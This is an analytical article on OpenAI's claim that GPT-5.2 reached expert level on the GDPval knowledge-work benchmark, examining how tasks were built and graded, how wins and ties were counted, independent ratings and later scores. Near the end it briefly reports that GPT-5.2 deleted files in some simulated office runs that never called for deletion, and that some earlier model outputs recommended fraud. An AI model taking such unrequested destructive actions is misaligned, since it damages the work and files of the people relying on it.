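# OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 matches professionals on GDPval knowledge-work tasks

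## What OpenAI announced and how GDPval works

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.2, a new family of large language models, and said that one of them matched human professionals at office work. The evidence was a score on GDPval, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) that OpenAI had built itself and published that September. GDPval consists of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, registered nurses, software developers and film editors. For each task, a model produces a deliverable, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal memo, and an expert compares it with one that a professional made for the same task.

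The main claim in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is that GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers, "beats or ties top industry professionals on 70.9% of comparisons". OpenAI called it "our first model that performs at or above a human expert level". For comparison, it reported 38.8% for GPT-5, its best model when GDPval came out. Both figures are win-or-tie rates, the share of comparisons in which the expert judged the model's deliverable as good as or better than the professional's. Near the top of the announcement, OpenAI used the stronger verb "outperforms" and did not mention ties in that sentence.

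Both passages limit the claim to "well-specified knowledge work tasks", meaning tasks for which somebody has already decided what the product should be, gathered the material and written down the requirements. How significant the claim is therefore depends on which tasks OpenAI collected and who judged the results.

### Why OpenAI built its own test

Economists mostly track the effects of AI through adoption rates, usage patterns and growth in gross domestic product (GDP). Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues call these lagging indicators in *GDPval*, the research paper behind the benchmark. Electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first. Testing models directly shows what they can do before those changes happen. Because of the same lag, models could score highly for years with very little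 visible change in the economy.

OpenAI also created GDPval because it was dissatisfied with existing tests. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI's launch post for GDPval, describes a progression from exam-style benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of questions across dozens of academic subjects, to SWE-Lancer, which uses paid freelance programming jobs. The exams bear little resemblance to daily work, and SWE-Lancer covers only programming. In Axios's *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), Tejal Patwardhan, the GDPval paper's first author, said GDPval was also a key way to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence, OpenAI's declared goal.

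OpenAI wrote the test, organised the grading and sells the product that scores well on it. This conflict of interest matters, though the first results show little sign of bias in OpenAI's favour. In September 2025 the top score, 47.6%, went to Claude Opus 4.1, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

### How OpenAI chose the occupations

To choose GDPval's occupations, OpenAI's researchers first took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, from real estate (13.8%) and government (11.3%) down to wholesale trade (5.8%) and information (5.4%). They then assigned each occupation to the sector that employs most of its workers, and picked the five predominantly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector. Retail trade supplied only four, so the total is 44. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a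 year.

To decide which occupations were "predominantly digital", the researchers used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. They asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to label each task 0 if it was primarily manual or physical and 1 if it was primarily digital or knowledge work. They then weighted each task using O*NET's ratings of frequency, importance and relevance. An occupation qualified if tasks labelled 1 made up at least 60% of the total weight.

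Counter and rental clerks, who hire out cars or tools, are an example of how this works. O*NET lists 16 tasks for them, with weights between 4.81% and 6.97%. GPT-4o labelled ten of these as digital, including computing charges, answering telephones, keeping records of transactions and advising customers on the care of merchandise. It labelled the other six as physical, including inspecting rental items and preparing merchandise for display. The weights of the ten digital tasks add up to 63.86%, so GDPval includes this occupation.

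The clerks narrowly meet the 60% threshold. The lowest-weighted of their ten digital tasks, recommending products and services, has a weight of 5.67%, so labeling any one of the ten physical would have taken them below it. Some of the labels could easily have been different. GPT-4o classified advising customers as digital, but greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as physical.

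Patwardhan and colleagues checked the measure against a framework that the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor published in 2011, which scores occupations by how much routine, manual and analytical work they contain. Occupations with a high digital share scored high on non-routine cognitive work and low on manual work. This supports the ranking of occupations from more to less digital, but it does not show whether a job that scores 64% is mostly computer work. OpenAI described the 60% threshold as a starting point.

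Critics of GDPval's coverage have the most grounds to question how high the digital scores are. Registered nurses score 0.810, which seems to imply that about four-fifths of nursing is digital, and lawyers score 1.000, though some of them spend their days in court. These scores are less surprising given that the label has only two values, and that talk and judgement count as digital whether or not a computer is involved. But the tasks in GDPval are narrower than the label, because the reviewers admitted only work done primarily on a computer. The nursing tasks therefore test the documents that nurses produce, such as care plans, and a reader who sees "registered nurses" on the list may think the result covers much more of nursing than it does.

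Coverage is also thin within each job. The published scores in the original study come from the gold subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation, whose prompts and reference files OpenAI has made public. O*NET lists 1,470 tasks for the 44 occupations, and the gold subset covers 208 of them, or 14.15%. Patwardhan and colleagues emphasise that GDPval covers the majority of O*NET "work activities", 26 of 41 in the gold subset, but these are very broad categories shared by all occupations, so it is much easier to cover most of them than most of the specific tasks. The full set of 1,320 GDPval tasks presumably covers more.

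People in the same occupation also disagree about what their job involves. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives the example of recreation workers. A camp director might think the whole job is running activities and renting equipment, while someone at a city community centre spends far more time on facility schedules and paperwork. Five tasks are unlikely to represent both jobs well.

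GDPval takes its name from GDP, which OpenAI used to choose the occupations but not to weight them in the score. General and operations managers earn a total of $477 billion a year and concierges $1.8 billion, yet each occupation has five tasks in the gold subset. A model's score is therefore closer to a simple average across occupations than to an average weighted by economic output.

Patwardhan and colleagues concede most of this. They call the benchmark a "limited, initial cut" of knowledge work, attribute the number of industries and occupations to budget constraints, and say they are enlarging it. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, similarly concludes that GDPval is useful but captures a narrow part of the relevant jobs. Acknowledging these limits is a fair defence of the paper, but they also apply to the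 December 2025 announcement, which relied on the same benchmark. In that announcement, "human expert level" can only mean expert level on this sample of tasks.

### How a task is made

Working professionals, whom OpenAI found through LinkedIn and direct outreach, wrote the tasks. Each needed at least four years of experience in the occupation, and the average was 14. Applicants also had to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and about one in ten did. Most live in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Their former employers include Goldman Sachs, Boeing, the US Department of Justice and Massachusetts General Hospital.

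Each task consists of a written request, accompanied by reference files in about two-thirds of cases, and a deliverable, which is the professional's own answer. The deliverable is later compared with the AI model's answer. OpenAI's launch post describes the deliverables as either actual pieces of work or products constructed in a similar way. Contributors had to leave out personal and confidential data, and they replaced any that slipped through with realistic fictional data. Brand and Burnham accordingly describe the tasks as devised by experts rather than commissioned by clients.

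New writers could contribute only after an experienced reviewer had approved their practice task. OpenAI's models first screened each submission and flagged possible problems, such as a task that looked like five minutes' work or did not belong to the occupation. Writers could ignore these flags. A general reviewer then checked the task against the project's requirements, and a reviewer from the same occupation judged whether it was representative and whether a colleague could complete it with the context provided. A third expert sent it back for revision until it met the standard. Each task received at least three human reviews, and the average was five. Most reviewers came from the same pool as the writers and had been promoted for good work, so the process is better at catching unclear or sloppy tasks than at correcting assumptions about typical tasks that writers and reviewers share.

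The conference poster for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one request in full. The model is to act as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii and write a standard operating procedure, as a PDF, for "hale club" reservations. The hale club is a secondary membership that lets new or prospective members live on the property before they buy a home there or while they build one. The request comes with two Word files, one listing the steps of the reservation process and the other containing screenshots of the software. The PDF must include every step, tool and system involved, use the screenshots as visual guidance, look professionally branded and work both in print and on screen. The concierge team, which handles these reservations, will use it as its official reference.

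This task shows what "well-specified" means in practice. Somebody has already worked out how a reservation should go, taken the screenshots, and decided that a PDF manual is the right way to fix inconsistent bookings. The remaining work is to organize the material, write it up clearly, place the images next to the right steps, and make the result look good. Plenty of people are paid to do this kind of work, but most of the decisions are made before it starts.

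Other tasks leave the worker to find more of the information. Brand and Burnham summarise one in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote in Excel from a price list and look up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm uses two field reports and a set of images to write a report on an insurance claim. A third asks for an email that answers a question about the Thrift Savings Plan, the retirement scheme for US federal employees. The expert graders rated the instructions for 89% of the gold tasks as about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work, and 8% as underspecified. The experts estimated that a gold task would take from half an hour to 100 hours, with a median of five hours.

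### How experts compare the work

GDPval relies on expert graders instead of an answer key. A grader from the relevant occupation receives the request, the reference files and the unlabeled competing deliverables, ranks the deliverables, and explains the ranking in writing. The grader judges each model deliverable to be better than, as good as, or worse than the professional's, and may weigh structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. Each comparison took over an hour on average, which suggests that graders looked beyond the layout.

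In the original study, the researchers ran each model three times on each of the 220 gold tasks and had three graders judge each result, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI said only that the verdicts came from expert human judges, and Brand and Burnham point out that the number of judges in later evaluations is unknown.

The blinding was imperfect, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. They removed model names from the files but left style and content unchanged, which gave graders clues. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok, xAI's model, occasionally referred to itself by name. It is hard to tell whether this raised or lowered the models' scores. Graders who recognized a model's work might have marked it down out of professional pride, or marked it up because they were impressed that a model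 could do the task at all.

### How far the graders agree

Two experts who look at the same pair of deliverables often reach different verdicts, and inter-rater agreement measures how often and by how much. Patwardhan and colleagues turn each verdict into a number H, which is 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same model deliverable the agreement is

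A = E[1 − |H₁ − H₂|],

where E stands for the average over pairs of graders. Identical verdicts score 1, a tie against a win or a loss scores 0.5, and opposite verdicts score 0.

Suppose that three graders judge a model's legal memo, and that two prefer it to the lawyer's while the third calls a tie. The three possible pairs score 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives an agreement of 0.67. On a second memo the verdicts are one win, one tie and one loss. The pairs now score 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and agreement falls to 0.33. Over the two memos it averages 0.5. In the original study the average over all deliverables with at least two graders was 70.8%, usually rounded to 71%. (That this nearly coincides with GPT-5.2's 70.9% is an accident. One number describes the graders and the other the model.)

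Whether 71% agreement is high depends on how often graders would agree by chance. Two graders who each tossed a coin between "model" and "professional" would agree half the time. If a weak model loses nine comparisons in ten, two graders who gave verdicts at random in that proportion would agree 82% of the time. The researchers found the highest agreement for the least capable models, which they attribute to those models' work being easier to tell from a professional's, but chance alone would produce some of this effect. Agreement is therefore probably below the 71% average on close comparisons, which are the ones that matter for a claim of parity. The researchers did not use standard statistics that correct for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha, because they considered them less suited to ordered scores (loss, tie, win). This is not a strong reason, since Krippendorff's alpha has a version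 for ordered data.

A single expert's verdict is weak evidence. When the researchers showed tasks that GPT-5 had lost to other experts from the same occupation, 23% of the new ratings favored the model's work. Five tasks per occupation are also too few to rank occupations, so the 70.9% applies to the whole pool of tasks and does not establish that GPT-5.2 matches lawyers or nurses in particular.

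The overall score is much more stable than the judgments behind it, because individual disagreements largely average out over many comparisons. Even if the nine comparisons on each task carried no more information than one, a score near 71% on 220 tasks would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. If OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on a set of that size, disagreement among graders cannot explain the 32-point rise from GPT-5.

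Averaging across graders does not remove a preference they share. If most experts slightly overrate work with an attractive layout, the score will be too high, and agreement statistics will not detect the problem because the experts will agree with one another. Brand and Burnham raise the same concern, noting that little is known about what OpenAI did to make experts judge as a paying customer would rather than by superficial qualities. The length of the comparisons and the written justifications offer some reassurance, but neither rules out a shared bias.

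Expert grading is slow and expensive, so OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which it offers to outside researchers as an experimental service. The grader is based on GPT-5 and predicts which of two deliverables an expert would prefer, using the request, the reference files and a rubric written by experts. By the same formula, it agrees with human graders 65.7% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe this as within five points of human agreement, which is accurate but slightly generous, since the grader is only 16 points above the 50% expected by chance and humans are 21 points above it. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks that the grader could not assess reliably, for example because it has no internet access and can run only Python code. It also agrees with experts less on the output of capable OpenAI models, which the researchers connect with earlier findings that language models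 favour their own writing. That weakness would make it a poor judge of GPT-5.2, but OpenAI says the 70.9% figure came from human judges.

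## What the 70.9% counts and why it rose from 38.8%

The 70.9% combines wins and ties, which an appendix to the GPT-5.2 announcement separates. Experts preferred GPT-5.2 Thinking's deliverable to the professional's in 49.8% of comparisons, which OpenAI calls clear wins. Another 21.1% were ties, and the professional won the remaining 29.1%. OpenAI gave corresponding figures for GPT-5 and for GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version of the model. The ties and losses in this table are calculated by subtraction.

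| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| Ties | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Losses | 61.2% | 29.1% | 25.9% |
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| "No ties" | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

The win-or-tie rate rose by 32.1 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking. Clear wins account for 14.3 of those points, and ties, where the expert saw no winner, account for 17.8, more than half of the rise. Counting ties also narrows the gap between the two versions of GPT-5.2, with Pro leading Thinking by 10.2 points on clear wins but only 3.2 points on wins or ties.

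The sixfold growth in ties is a little odd. Some growth makes sense, because a model that used to lose badly will come close before it wins. But graders may also have used the tie option more freely in the later round, and OpenAI does not say whether the graders or their instructions had changed. If they had, part of the 32-point rise would reflect a change in grading.

The "no ties" row helps with this problem, although OpenAI does not define it. If it left ties out, GPT-5.2 Thinking would score 63.1% (49.8 out of 78.9). If it counted each tie as half a win, the score would be 60.4%. The published 61.0% matches neither, so graders most likely had to pick a winner every time. If so, the rise is 23.9 points, and a greater willingness to call ties cannot explain it.

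The 70.9% is the share of comparisons that GPT-5.2 won or tied, though people often paraphrase it as "71% of tasks". Patwardhan and colleagues also count in tasks when they describe the 47.6% scored by Claude Opus 4.1, the September 2025 leader, as "just under half the tasks". In the original study, each task had nine comparisons. A model could reach 70.9% by winning or tying all nine on 156 of the 220 gold tasks and losing all nine on the other 64, or by winning or tying six or seven of the nine on every task. The difference would matter to an employer because the first model would fail completely at some jobs and the second at none. The published percentages are consistent with either pattern.

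### Where parity lies

OpenAI's charts mark 50% with a dashed line, which The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* describes as the baseline of human industry experts. That is the right place for the line only if graders never call a tie. Suppose that two workers are equally good and that graders call a tie in a share T of comparisons. Each worker wins half of the rest, so each has a win-or-tie rate of

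(1 − T)/2 + T = 50% + T/2.

With 21.1% of comparisons tied, GPT-5.2 Thinking's wins would equal its losses at a score of 60.6%. A model that scored 50% with that many ties would win 28.9% of comparisons and lose 50%. GPT-5.2 Thinking's 70.9% is ten points above parity, and it won 1.7 times as often as it lost. The claim that it performs "at or above a human expert level" therefore still holds. So does "outperforms", if that means winning more often than losing, though the model did not win outright in most comparisons.

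Each comparison sets the model's work against one deliverable by one professional. A second professional of the same standard would also lose many comparisons against these deliverables, but Patwardhan and colleagues report no test of one human against another, so it is unclear how much ordinary professional work varies. The professional who made the deliverable had an advantage because they also wrote the request. But the project paid contributors by the hour, at a rate of at least $40, and sometimes offered bonuses for throughput, subject to quality checks. The deliverables were probably competent, though not always their makers' best work.

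A model can also score near parity on the sample and still do poor work on similar tasks. Adam Karvonen, quoted in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, tried Claude Opus on his own manufacturing tasks and found it "completely awful", although it scored 47% on GDPval, close to parity. This is one person's experience with an earlier model, but five public tasks per occupation are too few to rule out such gaps.

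The phrase "our first model" refers only to OpenAI's models. Two competitors had already scored above 50% on the same test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.6% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.3%, according to the website Atoms, which took the figures from Fortune. Whether either had reached parity, winning at least as often as it lost, depends on how many of its comparisons were ties. Gemini 3 Pro lost 46.7% of its comparisons, so it lost more often than it won if graders called ties in more than 6.6% of them. For Claude Opus 4.5, the same would be true only if ties exceeded 19.2%.

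By 2026, OpenAI's researchers were describing the result more carefully. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote on their conference poster that several models match or exceed expert quality "in pairwise preferences", with the best at roughly 74%.

### What else changed after GPT-5

In the main results table of the GPT-5.2 announcement, OpenAI compared the new model with its direct predecessor, GPT-5.1 Thinking, on every benchmark except GDPval. OpenAI used GPT-5, then four months old, for the GDPval comparison and gave no score for GPT-5.1. The 32-point rise therefore covers two rounds of improvement.

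They also exceed the earlier trend. Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models improved roughly linearly, from 12.5% for GPT-4o through 35.2% for o3 to 39.0% for GPT-5 in their cost analysis. That rise of 26.5 points took 15 months, from GPT-4o's release in May 2024 to GPT-5's in August 2025. The next rise, to GPT-5.2, was larger and took four months. Part of the acceleration may come from the measure. Win rates change fastest when two competitors are close, because a small gain in quality then reverses many verdicts.

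Two differences in the test conditions could have contributed to the rise. OpenAI notes in the announcement that GPT-5.2 Thinking has new tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 Thinking lacks, and elsewhere advertises new features for making spreadsheets and presentations. GDPval tasks include making both kinds of file. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.2 Thinking at "heavy" reasoning effort, the highest setting that ChatGPT Pro subscribers could choose. Reasoning effort controls how much a model thinks before it answers.

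Patwardhan and colleagues ran the older models, GPT-5 and o3, at low, medium and high effort, and found gains of up to 6.1 percentage points for GPT-5 and 4.3 for o3. GPT-5's published score probably includes that gain already, because the paper labels the GPT-5 deliverables in its error analysis "high", so the 6.1 points should not be subtracted from the 32-point rise. Only the step from "high" to "heavy" could have given GPT-5.2 an advantage, and OpenAI has not said how much that step raised the score.

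Many of GPT-5's defects were obvious formatting errors, so in a second experiment the researchers wrote a general prompt that told the model to inspect its own files. The model had to convert every page or slide to an image, look for cut-off or overlapping text, check the layout with code, compare the files with the request, and open each one before submitting. The researchers also let the model fetch material from the web, had it produce four versions of each deliverable, and used another copy of GPT-5 to pick the best.

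The share of runs in which the model inspected its own output rose from 15% to 97%. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, disappeared. Egregious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64% but remained common. Experts preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often.

These experiments suggest that effort and self-checking alone would not have taken GPT-5 to 70.9%. Even if both gains applied in full to the 38.8%, they would add 11 points, about a third of the rise. The new file-making tools might raise the score more than a prompt does. OpenAI could also have trained GPT-5.2 to do these checks unprompted, as Patwardhan and colleagues recommended. That would improve the model, but more narrowly than a general gain in professional judgement would. Nobody outside OpenAI can work out exactly how much each change contributed to the 32-point rise,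 because OpenAI has not published GPT-5.2's score without the new tools or GPT-5's score with them.

### Do graders reward polish?

If a better layout can raise the score, graders may reward polish over substance. The September 2025 results give this some support. Claude Opus 4.1 led GPT-5 by almost nine points, even though GPT-5 was better at following instructions and made slightly fewer factual errors. Claude's particular strength was appearance, and it did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 was ahead on plain text.

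The researchers used a model to cluster the graders' written reasons into types of error. The figures below are percentages of all samples from each model, and the second and third rows add up the paper's narrower categories.

| Type of error | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Missing or wrong content or format | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
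| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |

The most common fault in all four models was not delivering what was requested, such as leaving out a file or section or using the wrong file type. Those are failures of substance, and they explain why Gemini and Grok did badly. Formatting matters more when comparing Claude with GPT-5, which differ more in formatting faults than in factual errors. Some formatting faults are also substantive, since a client cannot use a slide with half the text cut off.

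The labels cover at most 18% of GPT-5's samples, yet GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, so many of its losses are unexplained. In many of those, the grader presumably just preferred the professional's version, and a reader cannot tell how much of that preference was about looks. Factual errors may also be rare in the table because a wrong figure deep in a spreadsheet is harder for graders to notice than a broken chart.

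OpenAI published no such breakdown for GPT-5.2, only one judge's comment on an output that OpenAI called especially good. The judge praised the advice and the "surprisingly well designed layout" but noted that one of the two deliverables still had minor errors. A single comment chosen by OpenAI is weak evidence, but it shows that a grader could be impressed by work that contained errors.

Polish also matters because the blinding was imperfect. Black squares in a PDF would have identified a model's work even more clearly than its writing style did. If some experts marked down work they recognized as a model's, later models would gain just from looking more human. Either this or a real improvement would raise the win rate, so the two can't be separated using the win rate.

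### Outside checks

OpenAI's conflict of interest makes outside checks valuable. In its announcement, the company described no safeguard against tuning its models to the tasks. Peter Wildeford, also quoted in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, called GDPval "kinda fake" but admitted he had not studied it closely. He said he would wait for outside evaluators.

The main outside check is GDPval-AA, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which uses the 220 public tasks but runs and grades them differently. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, every model works through the same software, Stirrup, with a command line and web browsing. A judge then compares deliverables from two models without being told which model made which. In the first version, the judge was an AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

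The results become Elo ratings, a scale best known from chess. A model rated d points above another should win a share

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points implies winning about 64%.

GPT-5.2 came first in the December 2025 ratings with 1474, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 1410, GPT-5 at 1303, GPT-5.1 at 1241 and Gemini 3 Pro at 1206, according to the anonymous website *GDPval leaderboard*, which copied the ratings. The margins of error were around 45 points. When Artificial Analysis added the test to its main index in January 2026, GPT-5.2 still led Claude, but by only 29 points (1428 to 1399), according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. A lead of that size means winning about 54% of comparisons.

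The GDPval-AA ratings are the best evidence that the rise from GPT-5 was genuine. GPT-5.2 led GPT-5 by 171 points. OpenAI's "no ties" scores against the same professionals, 37.1% for GPT-5 and 61.0% for GPT-5.2, convert to a gap of 169 points on the Elo scale. The match is partly luck, given the margins of error. But both models had the same tools on GDPval-AA, so the new ChatGPT tools cannot explain the gap there. Favouritism by the judge cannot explain it either, because the judge was a competitor's model and ranked its own work well below GPT-5.2's. The remaining explanations are the model itself and a higher effort setting. GPT-5.1 scored no better than GPT-5, which suggests that OpenAI did not make GPT-5.2's gain look larger by leaving GPT-5.1 out of the comparison.

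However, GDPval-AA and the human experts disagree about Gemini 3 Pro, which weakens the check. The experts put it 14.5 points ahead of GPT-5, while GDPval-AA puts it 97 Elo points behind. Gemini may do better in Google's own app than in Stirrup, or the AI judge and the experts may use different criteria. The AI judge could also favor attractive work, as the experts do, in which case their agreement would not show that the work was correct.

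### Later scores

OpenAI published human-graded GDPval scores until April 2026. The table shows the percentage of wins or ties, dated by the release that reported each score.

| Model | Reported | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | March 2026 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |
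| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |

GPT-5.2's score was OpenAI's best for about three months. In a footnote to the GPT-5.4 results, OpenAI says it ran the new model at "xhigh" effort and GPT-5.2 at "heavy", which is slightly lower, so a little of the 12-point gain may come from the setting. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) shows a gain of only 1.9 points over GPT-5.4, and in both generations the more expensive Pro version scored slightly lower than the standard one. With 220 tasks, a score near 85% has a margin of error of up to five points, so the test could barely distinguish GPT-5.5 from Claude Opus 4.7, though Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly behind.

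When experts disagree about the same pair of deliverables, some will always prefer the professional's work, so scores would probably level off well below 100%. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this and suggested replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models. OpenAI in effect did so in July 2026. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports GDPval-AA ratings of 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,760 for Claude Fable 5, but no human-graded GDPval score. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as state of the art on professional work, but the scores it cites come from tests of mathematics, abstract reasoning and hacking. OpenAI does not appear to have published a GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra or its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

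In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) also changed GDPval-AA, setting human work at 1000 points and replacing the single judge with a rotating panel of leading AI models. These changes make it possible to compare the AI judges with the human experts. The July ratings imply that GPT-5.5 would beat the professionals' work about 94% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 45%. The experts rated the models' work as good as or better than the professionals' 84.9% and 67.3% of the time, respectively. Both sets of graders therefore placed GPT-5.5 above the human baseline, but the AI judges placed Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly below it while the experts placed it above. Whether a model is at "expert level" can depend on who grades it and which software it runs in.

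GDPval-AA still separates strong models from weaker ones, but it no longer separates the very best from each other. On the version 2.1 leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points. No OpenAI model is in the top 15. In June, GDPval-AA had the largest weight of any test in Artificial Analysis's main index, at 20%. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that the company had removed it from the index by version 5.0.1. The knowledge-work test with the most weight is now AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis (2026) added in September and whose tasks are private so that developers can't tune their models to them.

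## Whether the result carries over to real work

GDPval's tasks are fully specified and end with the model's first attempt, so the model cannot ask questions or revise its work after comments. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge (what experienced staff know but have never written down), personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. They say they are working on more interactive versions.

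Even a perfect test of core tasks would cover only roughly half of the working hours of financial analysts, management consultants and lawyers, according to a survey of 227 of them in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026). Respondents estimated that core activities took up 47% of their time, and that the rest went on administration, communication, meetings, learning and unproductive time. GDPval does cover some of this other work, since it includes some emails and administrative documents.

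GDPval tasks also leave out some of the difficulties of office work. Brand and Burnham point out that the model receives only the files it needs, whereas office workers have to pick the right ones out of many, keep several jobs going at once and follow company policy. They also found that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has passed, such as one that asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A newer model with web access can look up what happened, which could raise its score, but only by five points even if it turned every affected task from a loss into a win.

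### Shorter prompts and longer tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues tested one of these gaps by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find a figure in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5's win rate fell, and the researchers say the model struggled in particular to work out the missing context. They used an earlier version of the gold subset, so these win rates are not comparable with GPT-5's published score.

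This result supports the worry about vague instructions, but it does not show that people handle them better. The professional whose work was used for comparison had written the full request. Another professional who saw only the short version might also have guessed wrong.

Models of GPT-5's generation also did best on tasks that take a professional up to two hours, and their win rates declined steadily as tasks got longer. Longer tasks have more parts, so a grader has more places to find something missing. GPT-5.2 may have narrowed both gaps, but OpenAI has not published either analysis for it.

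### How bad the losses are

Losses on GDPval range from slightly weaker work to dangerous errors. The researchers asked other experts to rate how serious the failures were in deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that a client could use the work although the professional's was stronger. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", meaning that the work was harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

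GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so catastrophic failures made up just under 2% of all its comparisons. If the same share of GPT-5.2's losses were catastrophic, the figure would be about 0.9%, but nobody has published severity ratings for GPT-5.2.

Whether 1% is tolerable depends on what an error costs, which a preference score does not measure. Suppose that a firm gives a model 100 reports that a professional used to write. The model's version is better in 71 cases, each time by $100. In 28 cases it is worse by $100, and in one it contains an error that costs the firm $50,000. The model wins 71% of the comparisons, and the firm's result is

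71 × $100 − 28 × $100 − $50,000 = −$45,700.

If the last report had also been worse by only $100, the firm would have gained $4,200 and the score would still have been 71%. In this example, a single error that costs more than $4,300 outweighs the benefit of the other 99 reports.

Professionals make expensive mistakes too, so the relevant comparison is between the model's rate of such mistakes and theirs. GDPval doesn't estimate the difference, because Patwardhan and colleagues report severity ratings only for model deliverables that lost to the professional's, not for the professionals' own work or for winning model deliverables with errors the grader missed.

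There is a little direct evidence that GPT-5.2 makes rare errors. Vidgen and colleagues ran it 3,840 times on simulated office tasks, none of which called for deleting anything. It deleted files in 21 runs, or about one in 180, which was more than any of the other seven models they tested. They don't report how much damage the deletions would have done.

### How commentators received the claim

In *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI at work. Mollick called the new score "a very big deal" and GDPval probably the most economically relevant measure of AI ability. He is right that few tests come closer to paid office work, but he counted ties as wins when he wrote that GPT-5.2 "wins 71% of the time".

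Mowshowitz thought GPT-5.2 was a smaller advance than its benchmark scores implied. He cited noise in the grading and the mixed reports he had collected from users. One user got a very compelling first draft of an investment-banking spreadsheet after 25 minutes. Another waited nearly an hour for GPT-5.2 Pro to make a business presentation and got an error message. But people who volunteer opinions on a new model are not a representative sample, and many of these opinions concerned its speed, its personality or its coding. The outside ratings on GDPval-AA also showed a large gain over GPT-5. Still, a model can make better documents without being much help to somebody who mostly asks it quick questions.

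Brand and Burnham argue that even a near-perfect score would not mean that AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are self-contained. They think workers would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do with coding agents. In OpenAI's defence, its claim covers only "well-specified" tasks, not whole professions, and the shift that Brand and Burnham describe would still be a big change. Brand and Burnham also expect progress on GDPval to correlate with real usefulness.

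The sceptic Peter Wildeford was waiting for results from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, or from the Remote Labor Index.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers had already done for clients. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, developed it with Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. In *Remote Labor Index*, the paper that introduced it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) argue that GDPval shows how much AI could help workers but does not measure whether AI can complete a project from start to finish.

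The researchers hired freelancers through Upwork and paid an average of $41 for samples of past work, each with its brief, input files and finished product. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the mean was 28.9 hours and $633. The projects include product animations, architectural plans, 3D models, music arrangements and data analysis. The researchers left out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, so this test shares many of GDPval's omissions.

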